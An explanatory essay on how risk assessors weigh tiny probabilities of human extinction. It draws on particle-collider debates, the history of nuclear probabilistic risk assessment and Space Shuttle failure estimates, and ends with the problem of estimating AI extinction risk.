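# Giving tiny probabilities of extinction overwhelming weight: the risk-assessment methods and their critics

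## The calculation and the disagreement about it

Some risk assessors judge how much a danger of human extinction matters by multiplying the probability that an event kills everyone by the number of people who would die. Because the world's population is so large, the product can be large even when the probability is tiny. Some people conclude that slightly reducing the probability should take precedence over almost any other use of money. Physicists have debated this reasoning in relation to particle colliders, and AI researchers are debating it now.

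The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million). This assumes that "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a reduction from 5% to 4.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the original probability, 5% would fall only to 4.995%, and the expected number of lives saved would be 410,000.

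Eight million is an average over possible outcomes, none of which has eight million survivors. If the mathematicians lower the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, their work makes no difference to who lives in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he is unsure how worried people should be and the stakes are high.

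### The terms

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, so it is higher for longer periods. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites an estimate of one in 100 million per year for a collision between the Earth and an asteroid 10 km across. If every such collision caused human extinction, the extinction risk from this cause would be one in 100 million for a year and about one in a million for a century.

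Existential risk is broader than extinction risk because it also includes the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two outcomes that people could survive: an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over its direction. If extinction had a 2% probability this century and the survivable outcomes a further 3%, extinction risk would be 2% and existential risk 5%. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is early extinction.

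Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning €100 has an expected value of €50. Accident risk assessors usually count deaths instead of euros. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies is 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die is 0.0005.

Expected utility keeps the same formula but replaces the amounts with numbers for how much each outcome matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* takes an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 imagined a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats for any buyer. A rich man does well to buy it but a pauper does not, because losing 9,000 ducats would matter more to the pauper than gaining 11,000.

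The same entry shows how much depends on the size of these numbers. A walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Getting wet scores 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella scores 5, and staying dry without one scores 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Likewise, an assessor of extinction risk needs to know how much worse extinction is than other disasters, not just that it is worse.

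Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with an equal or better expected value. Someone who would swap the €50 lottery ticket for a certain €30 is risk-averse about money. Someone who is risk-averse about lives might prefer the option above with 0.001 expected deaths to the one with 0.0005, because they consider fifty people dying together a far worse kind of disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that maximising expected utility rules out this preference if every death counts equally, and reports that critics object to the method for this reason.

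The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department bases this figure on what individuals will pay to lower their own risk of dying, not on the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

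### An experiment worth $10 billion

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory plans an experiment with a new technology, and the benefits are worth $10 billion. According to its safety report, the chance that the experiment causes human extinction is one in a billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8.2. Cancelling the experiment would therefore cost about $1.2 billion per death averted, some 86 times the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation would pay. On these figures the experiment goes ahead. It would be cancelled only if the probability of extinction were above about one in 12 million.

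Gowers's example applies the same method to the same population but reaches the opposite conclusion, because its probability is a million times higher. At $14.2 million each, 8.2 million expected lives are worth about $116 trillion, far more than almost any research programme would cost.

The laboratory has a real precedent. Before a heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States started running, physicists considered whether its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical grounds for thinking this impossible. One group also used astronomical observations to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe over the machine's ten-year life. Kent multiplied that bound by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the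 question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

For any one person, a risk of 2 in 100 million is about as large as a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which nobody plans a life around, but Kent points out that the collider imposes this risk on everybody at once. Anyone who is even slightly risk-averse about lives, he argues, must count a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people as at least as bad as killing 120 for certain, and no government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120. He adds that the figure is an upper bound and that the true risk may well be zero, as current theory implies.

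Kent's test and the price test can give different results. He guesses that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten certain deaths from the collider, so the invented experiment, with 8.2 expected deaths, barely passes his test, although it passes the price test by a factor of 86. Many moral philosophers would say that what a government would spend to save a life is a different question from Kent's, which is what a laboratory may do to people who never agreed to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk argues that treating risks as mere mixtures of probable outcomes cannot distinguish the dangers people choose from those that others impose on them.

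### Three claims about the size of the risk

People who argue for spending heavily to prevent extinction may be making any of three claims, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

One claim is that **the risk is tiny but the stakes are high enough to justify cancelling**. Someone can accept the laboratory's estimate of one in a billion and still argue that 8.2 billion deaths understate the loss, most often because extinction would also prevent the lives of a very large number of future people.

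Another is that **the risk is substantial**. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Other forecasts are much lower. AI forecasting systems that Harford describes put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

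These percentages often measure different things. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists 10–25% as the probability of human extinction given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But *An International Agreement* quotes Amodei giving the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and a great many people might survive that. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs a separate argument, since people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some could survive even an unprecedented disaster.

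The remaining claim is that **the risk is unknown**. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, describing such figures as speculation made to look rigorous through "pseudo-quantification". Shendruk calls them hunches with a percent sign, and the spread of answers supports that description. In a 2022 exercise with 169 experts in AI and forecasting, estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, and the highest group median was 4.75%.

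The objection that no data support the numbers most weakens the claim that the risk is substantial, because that claim consists of a number. It also weakens any argument that relies on a probability of one in a billion, a figure that requires far more precision than 10% does. People who say the risk is unknown already accept the objection, but they face a different problem, since a government must still decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but also that governments have to set priorities and spend little effort on risks such as alien invasion.

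De Rujula's "absurd" is an objection only to the claim that the stakes alone should decide. The same is true of the worry about Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger can extract any sum by promising a large enough reward at a small enough probability. Neither objection applies to someone who believes Hubinger's figure. A 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths, and at the usual value of a statistical life, that justifies giving up the $10 billion more than a million times over, even without counting future people.

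Evidence about how extinction would happen is relevant to the claim that the risk is substantial. A scientist at the RAND Corporation argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human would be hard even for AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into a hazard, the thing exposed to it, and that thing's vulnerability, and complains that people who warn of AI extinction leave the hazard and the vulnerability vague. Someone who argues from the size of the stakes can accept both points and lower the probability a thousandfold without changing the conclusion, which makes critics suspicious of the argument. A speaker who begins at 10% and, when pressed, retreats to "even one in a million would be enough" has switched claims and must answer new objections.

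Gowers's calculation assumes an extinction risk of at least 0.1%, since a smaller risk could not be reduced by a tenth of a percentage point. The small probability in his example is the mathematicians' chance of making the difference. Working on a large risk that one group can barely influence can have the same expected value as making a decision that would remove a tiny risk, but the evidence needed for each is quite different.

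### The steps of an assessment

The methods for the early steps of an assessment come from engineering, and the pricing of rare losses comes from insurance. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Safety and Risk*, notes that probability multiplied by monetary damage is sometimes called the "insurance formula". Some of the disputes concern expected utility in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be measured on a common scale, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. All four apply to extinction, which also raises some challenges of its own.

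1. *Estimating the probability.* Engineers work from the failure records of components, and critics object that a technology without precedent has no such records, so that the number reports only somebody's degree of belief.
2. *Allowing for error.* Critics say that the chance of a mistake in the laboratory's safety report is far greater than one in a billion, and that the stated figure therefore cannot be taken at face value.
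3. *Valuing the loss.* If the assessor adds future generations to the dead, critics ask, in Kent's phrase, "a cost to whom?", since people who never exist are not around to lose anything.
4. *Setting a price on protection.* Insurance pays survivors out of a pool of many separate losses, and critics doubt that its reasoning carries over to a loss that happens once and leaves no one to compensate.
5. *Deciding whether the probability is too small to count.* Critics of the multiplication want a cut-off below which an outcome drops out of the decision, and its defenders reply that any particular cut-off is arbitrary.
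6. *Choosing what to do.* Critics object to treating cancellation as the safe option, because an abandoned experiment might have led to a discovery that saved a great many lives.

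## Estimating the chance of an engineering accident that has not yet happened

The laboratory's estimate of one in a billion can't come from counting past cases, because no experiment has ever caused human extinction. Nuclear engineers faced a milder form of this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to know how often the core of a large power reactor would melt but had almost no accidents to count. Their solution was probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of a large accident from the probabilities of smaller failures that have happened many times.

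### From component failures to accidents

A PRA starts with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which runs forwards in time. The tree branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and the branches end in outcomes ranging from a routine shutdown to a melted core. For each safety system, the analysts also draw a fault tree, which runs backwards from the system's failure to its possible causes. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, explain that these trees consist only of "and" and "or" junctions. If water can flow through either of two open valves, the flow stops only when both close, so the two closures meet at an "and". If any one of several faults is enough to cause a failure, they meet at an "or".

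The analysts multiply probabilities at an "and", provided the failures are independent. At an "or" they add them, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Suppose a backup pump fails to start if its motor has seized, its power supply is dead or someone has left a valve shut, and that these faults occur in 5, 3 and 2 of every 10,000 attempts. The pump then fails in about 10 of every 10,000 attempts, or 1 in 1,000. Engineers can know such numbers because motors and valves break down often enough, in enough places, to leave records.

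Suppose that a plant has two of these pumps, that either one can cool the reactor, and that the normal cooling stops once in ten years. If the pumps fail independently, both fail in one demand out of a million, and the accident rate is 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers can calculate this figure without waiting for an accident. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the fault trees used in such calculations to Bell Labs, whose engineers devised them in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme.

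A plant can have many kinds of accident, some small and fairly common, others large and rare. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed judging a reactor by this whole range. He plotted the frequency of accidents against their size, measured by the release of radioactive iodine, and drew a curve marking the highest frequency he would accept for each size. If only the expected release mattered, a release ten times as large would be acceptable a tenth as often. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to require the largest accidents to be rarer still. His curve is an early case of engineers writing risk aversion into a design rule.

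Comparing accidents with the curve one at a time can miss an excessive total risk, because a plant might have a thousand possible sequences of failures, each just under the limit, that together far exceed it. A PRA therefore has to add up the risks of all the sequences, which requires the analysts to think of every one.

### Failures that strike together

Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates is correct only if the pumps fail independently. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of two pumps that break down because somebody maintained both incorrectly, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that also stops the other pump, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, and the accident rate is about 1 in 100,000 a year instead of 1 in 10 million.

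That hundredfold difference comes from a single number, the share of failures with a common cause, which nobody can measure by testing pumps one at a time. Adding more pumps hardly helps if the common causes stop all of them. A third pump would lower the rate for independent failures to 1 in 10 billion a year, but the true rate would stay at about 1 in 100,000.

The laboratory's figure could have the same weakness. Suppose its experiment has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 times, and that everyone dies if all three fail. If the safeguards are independent, the probability of extinction is one in a billion, the figure in the safety report. If one failure in ten disables all three, the probability is about 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths rises from 8.2 to about 820,000, and preventing them at $14.2 million each would be worth over $11 trillion, compared with the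 experiment's $10 billion in benefits. The experiment would fail the price test even if only about one failure in 12,000 disabled all three.

Around 1970, engineers disagreed about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when it was needed. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards can produce figures this small. Five safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in 1,000 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's advisory committee, allowed for causes that could disable several safeguards at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 demands. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. According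 to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability of the accident between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and the regulator's adviser called General Electric's figure "nonsense".

The dispute led the regulator's staff to set informal goals for the yearly chance of a major accident: one in a million overall, and one in 10 million for any single sequence leading to it. Nobody could use operating experience to check whether a plant met these goals. By a statistical rule of thumb, 95% confidence that a yearly rate is below one in 10 million requires about 30 million accident-free reactor-years, which 400 reactors would take 75,000 years to accumulate.

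### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full PRA of a nuclear plant had a political as well as a technical purpose. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Bartel reports that when they asked experts how likely this was, some refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that such a number could exist. When the government tried to update the work in 1965, Wellock writes, one contractor had so little operating data that it could only put the rate of major accidents at no more than one per reactor every 500 years. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion.

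The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hoped a better study would supersede the frightening study from 1957. In 1972 it approached Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, the commission's technical adviser, was persuaded but uneasy, and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

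The work took about 60 people three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulation of nuclear power, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. For the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The result surprised the people who had commissioned it, because regulators had usually guessed one in a million.

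The team also concluded that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. The most likely kind would kill fewer than one person on average. The worst one it calculated would cause 3,300 early deaths and had a probability of about one in a billion. According to the executive summary, an accident at one of the 100 reactors that killed 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many, at one in a million a year. The team estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

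Congressman Morris Udall thought the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the commission appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They reported in 1978 that they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had, in general, "greatly" understated the uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions. The team they reviewed had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which made reactors look safer than they were. It had also given operators no credit for ingenuity during an accident, and had often chosen cautious values for uncertain numbers because regulators habitually do so. Both choices made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The reviewers could not determine which errors were larger. Some of the difficulties came from the trees, which treat a valve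 as open or closed even though a real valve may leak. A fire can't be reduced to "fire" and "no fire" branches either, because some fires go out in minutes and others burn for hours.

The two groups also disagreed about completeness. Rasmussen's team conceded that it couldn't prove it had thought of every accident, but argued that its systematic search was unlikely to have missed one that would change the total risk much. Lewis and colleagues replied that completeness is impossible in principle, so any such result remains open to doubt and revision. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team had concluded.

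The reviewers did not object to using judgement. They pointed out that the odds on a horse race are subjective probabilities, or measures of people's degrees of belief, and that over many races they match the results remarkably well. But bettors and handicappers see the results of thousands of races, and in 1975 nobody estimating the chance of a meltdown had that kind of practice.

In a policy statement of January 1979, the commission withdrew its support for the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk reliable. The statement also endorsed wider use of PRA where the data were good enough, but newspapers reported the criticism. A few days later, in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had either overstated or understated the risk. Asked whether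 nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, he said it was not, but that "we're not as clear about the safety".

The other guests drew different conclusions from this. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that with so much uncertainty nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, replied that the plants' safety had always rested on design standards and several layers of backup, not on Rasmussen's numbers, and that no one had died in a nuclear accident at a power plant in more than twenty years. Kendall was right, but the same uncertainty meant that reactors could also be much safer than the study had estimated. The safety record Taylor cited was too short to settle the matter. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors, and at one meltdown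 in 20,000 reactor-years, or even one in 2,000, the most likely number of meltdowns in that time is zero.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which Science Applications, Inc. wrote for the electricity companies' research institute, argued that WASH-1400 could have understated the risk by a factor of less than four, and had most likely overstated it by a factor of 12. It agreed with Lewis that the study had understated its uncertainty, and judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, a 1981 article in *Nuclear Technology*, reached the same limit of four on any understatement of the risk by comparing the study's prediction with the operating record of civilian and naval reactors.

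### Three Mile Island and the revival of PRA

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the commission's statement, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed the cooling system stopped, and their backups failed to supply water. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. While cooling water escaped through the valve, the operators misunderstood what was happening and shut off pumps they needed.

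Before Rasmussen's study, safety work had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved both. It also predicted that the containment would hold in most severe accidents, and little radiation escaped in this one. But the team's trees for a reactor of the same general type, built by a different company, contained no sequence in which the operators turned off the pumps because they had misread an instrument.

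The accident restored the method's reputation. The commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered PRA important for licensing, designing new reactors and planning inspections. *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, the agency's short history of the study, attributes part of the recovery to the fact that analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. In a second major study, which covered five plants and appeared in 1990, the agency acknowledged that nobody can calculate the frequency of core damage with certainty, and presented it as a probability distribution.

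Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's review group and later directed research for the regulator, has judged the original study more favorably than the group did in 1978. Looking back after 40 years, he told an audience at the commission that Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequency estimates were "more or less right".

### Predictions and accidents since 1975

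Later accidents provide a rough test of Budnitz's judgement. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, report that PRAs of individual plants usually give a core damage frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and lower for the newest designs. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for some 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Three accidents had damaged reactor cores in that time, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, or five if each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima counts separately.

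The table gives the number of accidents to expect at different rates and the chance of seeing at least three.

| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 10,000–15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 8% to 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Rasmussen's figure) | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.4% to 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.015% to 0.05% |

The record casts serious doubt on the most optimistic PRAs as descriptions of the world's reactors, and some doubt on Rasmussen's figure. The observed rate is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000, four to ten times his estimate. The industry had allowed for a factor of less than four.

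But Rasmussen's team studied two American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different design. The United States has had one meltdown in the half-century since the study, with roughly 100 reactors running for most of that time. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown over such a period would be around one in five, so the American record is compatible with his figure. If the true rate were 12 times lower, as Science Applications thought most likely, the chance would be about 2%. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

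The gap is wider for large releases of radioactive material. Typical PRAs put these at no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which implies about 0.1 such releases over the same history, while Sornette and colleagues count between two and four. For a larger sample, they also examined 99 nuclear incidents and accidents that had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage. They concluded that the older PRA curves had underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. The real losses had a fat tail, meaning that their frequency fell only slowly as their size increased, whereas the PRA curves fell steeply. They suggest that the trees miss cascades, in which the damage from one failure causes the next.

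Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, repeated the exercise with 174 events. They found that accidents had become less frequent, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, and estimated the current rate of events costing over $20 million at 2 or 3 a year per 1,000 reactors. After 1980 the typical accident also cost less, but the distribution of costs had a fatter tail. Fukushima alone accounted for almost 60% of all the damage in the database. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. Such a forecast depends heavily on the few largest accidents and assumes that past patterns will continue.

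According to Wheatley and colleagues, PRA specialists respond to these comparisons by saying that the method is sound and that critics ignore the limited scope of most applications. Many PRAs cover only normal operation, or only failures that begin inside the plant, and so leave out events such as earthquakes and floods. Many also treat each reactor as a single unit in undisturbed surroundings, but at Fukushima an earthquake and then a tsunami struck several reactors at once and knocked out the emergency power. This response defends the method, but it also means that the total from such a PRA is not the probability of a meltdown from all causes.

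Another reply is that reactors keep changing. After the loss of control at an experimental reactor in Idaho in the 1950s, regulators required designs that naturally damp a rise in power. The Windscale fire of 1957 in Britain led to multiple barriers against radiation, and Three Mile Island led to realistic simulators for training operators. Since each accident happens to a different generation of plants, some experts conclude that the historical rate can't be applied to today's reactors and that the true risk is unknowable. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers have the same difficulty with every client who learns from mistakes, and still find stable patterns in the losses. The falling accident rate supports part of each position, since it shows that engineers did learn and that the statistics were good enough to detect the improvement.

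### The Space Shuttle

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s, then backed away from them because the estimates were so uncertain. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, asked people at the agency how likely they had thought such a loss was. He wrote in his appendix to the commission's report that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for centuries and expect to lose only one.

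Feynman found a better guide in the history of other rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of uncrewed rockets, about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from early mistakes that engineers had since corrected. Feynman thought that with special care over parts and inspections, a failure rate of 1 in 100 might be attainable, but probably not 1 in 1,000.

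NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been 39% if the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000. The two losses clearly refute the 1 in 100,000 estimate, which expressed managers' confidence and did not come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

NASA later carried out PRAs of the Shuttle, including a retrospective one that put the risk at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and around 1 in 90 for the last ones. If the risk was 1 in 10, the programme was lucky, because the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss was only 8%. The retrospective figures are much closer to the record than the managers' were, but they are weaker evidence for the method than a successful prediction would be, because the analysts already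 knew about both accidents and their causes.

### When a PRA deserves trust

PRA works best on machines made of familiar parts. Engineers know the failure rates of a new reactor's pumps and valves from other plants, even if nobody has combined them in quite this way before. Lewis and colleagues advised the regulator not to use PRA for absolute probabilities unless it had adequate data and could state the uncertainty. Where the data were thin, they thought analysts could still use the trees to set an upper or lower limit, or to map how an accident might unfold, without pressure to quantify everything. Stating a wider range can account only for errors inside the calculation, not for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong.

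Analysts must also set a boundary around the system. They can list what might go wrong inside a plant more easily than what might reach it from outside, and they have particular trouble accounting for people. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and operators had to improvise repairs to shut the reactor down. The fire was a common cause of many failures, and the repairs were the sort of human action that Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify. Researchers who adapt PRA to AI face a harder version of this problem, because the system they assess may itself respond to the safeguards.

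Finally, engineers need near misses to learn from. Lewis wanted an independent agency to study minor reactor incidents as investigators study aircraft accidents, to discover "those things which pure theoretical methodology won't tell us about". Engineers also have to learn the right lesson, though. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through. Officials took this to mean that the seals had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood what was happening.

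Many defenders of PRA consider the total less important than what analysts discover while calculating it. Rasmussen's team found that in one type of reactor, a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, contributed most to the chance of a meltdown. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978. The discovery was useful whether the total was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, because an error that changes the estimated probability of every accident sequence by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. Sornette and colleagues write that specialists have long regarded PRA mainly as a basis for technical discussion between regulators and industry, not as a measure of the true risk.

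A ranking can also be wrong if the analysts have overlooked an accident sequence or underrated a common cause of failure, but an imperfect ranking can still help improve a plant. The laboratory could also use probabilistic risk assessment to find and strengthen its weakest safeguard. To decide whether to run the experiment at all, it would still need to know whether the total probability of an accident was above or below one in 12 million.

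## Estimating the chance of extinction from a technology without precedent

Reactor engineers could start from the failure records of pumps and valves, but an assessor of a new kind of technology may have no such records and must then justify the estimate in some other way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory from which the probability follows, or personal judgement. They think past cases and theory together can support an estimate for asteroid impacts, but that none of the three can support one for extinction by AI.

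They object to using such forecasts to justify laws, but not to using them as research or as an aid to private decisions. They write that someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby owes nobody an explanation, but a government that restricts what people may do has to give them reasons, and an expert's estimate of 10% is a reason only if the expert can explain the number.

### Past cases

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking up how often similar drivers have crashed. The insurer has to choose this group of similar drivers, called the reference class. It could be drivers in the same city, or drivers of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

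The choice of reference class matters more for political events. In 2015 forecasters wanted to know whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each of which has its own history. Tetlock thinks even the collapse of the Soviet Union belonged to some useful reference class.

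People who estimate the risk from AI have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons can show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. They admit that this case differs from the Greek one only in degree. Species have wiped out other species, but to get a probability from that history, the assessor has to decide how closely AI resembles an invading species, and the answer depends almost entirely on that decision.

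The laboratory with the $10 billion experiment faces the same problem. Suppose 100,000 earlier physics experiments were relevant and none ended the world. By the rule of thumb that regulators applied to reactors, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3 in 100,000. If the relevant experiments are just the 300 that created some new form of matter, the limit rises to 1 in 100. Both limits are far above one in 12 million, the probability at which the experiment fails the price test. The laboratory would need about 35 million similar experiments without a catastrophe to get below that.

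### Theory, and the case of asteroids

No asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe has struck in recorded history. But astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. Suppose a planet receives 1,000 impacts a century of at least one unit of energy, 100 of at least ten units and 10 of at least a hundred. Each tenfold rise in energy makes impacts ten times rarer, so an impact of at least a million units should occur about once in 100,000 years.

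The other half of the estimate comes from theory. Using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics, researchers can calculate how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the skies long enough to destroy agriculture worldwide.

Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones is reasonable because the same physical process produces both. Where one failure can set off another, as in a reactor, the largest losses can be much more frequent than a smooth curve implies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the unknowns with AI concern technical progress and politics, and that nobody knows how to write equations for those. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, and guessing how many that is. These assumptions are much less certain than the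 ones about dust, and they don't help estimate whether people would lose control of the AI.

The laboratory has a better basis for estimating its risk than someone forecasting AI. Its experiment, like those at the Brookhaven collider, is a physical process, so a well-tested theory could in principle justify a probability as low as one in a billion, although the theory or the calculation could still be wrong.

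A reader who commented on the essay pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody intervenes, and a government can use that estimate to work out what a deflection mission is worth. If astronomers instead assumed the mission would succeed, they would report a risk near zero, and somebody might cancel the mission because the risk was so low. AI exists only because people build it, and its developers try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore hard to say what the risk "without precautions" would be. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for this subject. That seems too strong, since a forecaster can state the conditions, such as no new safety laws. But a percentage alone doesn't show whether the forecaster expects precautions, and a 1% estimate that assumes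 strict laws is no reason to repeal them.

### Personal judgement and the tournament of 2022

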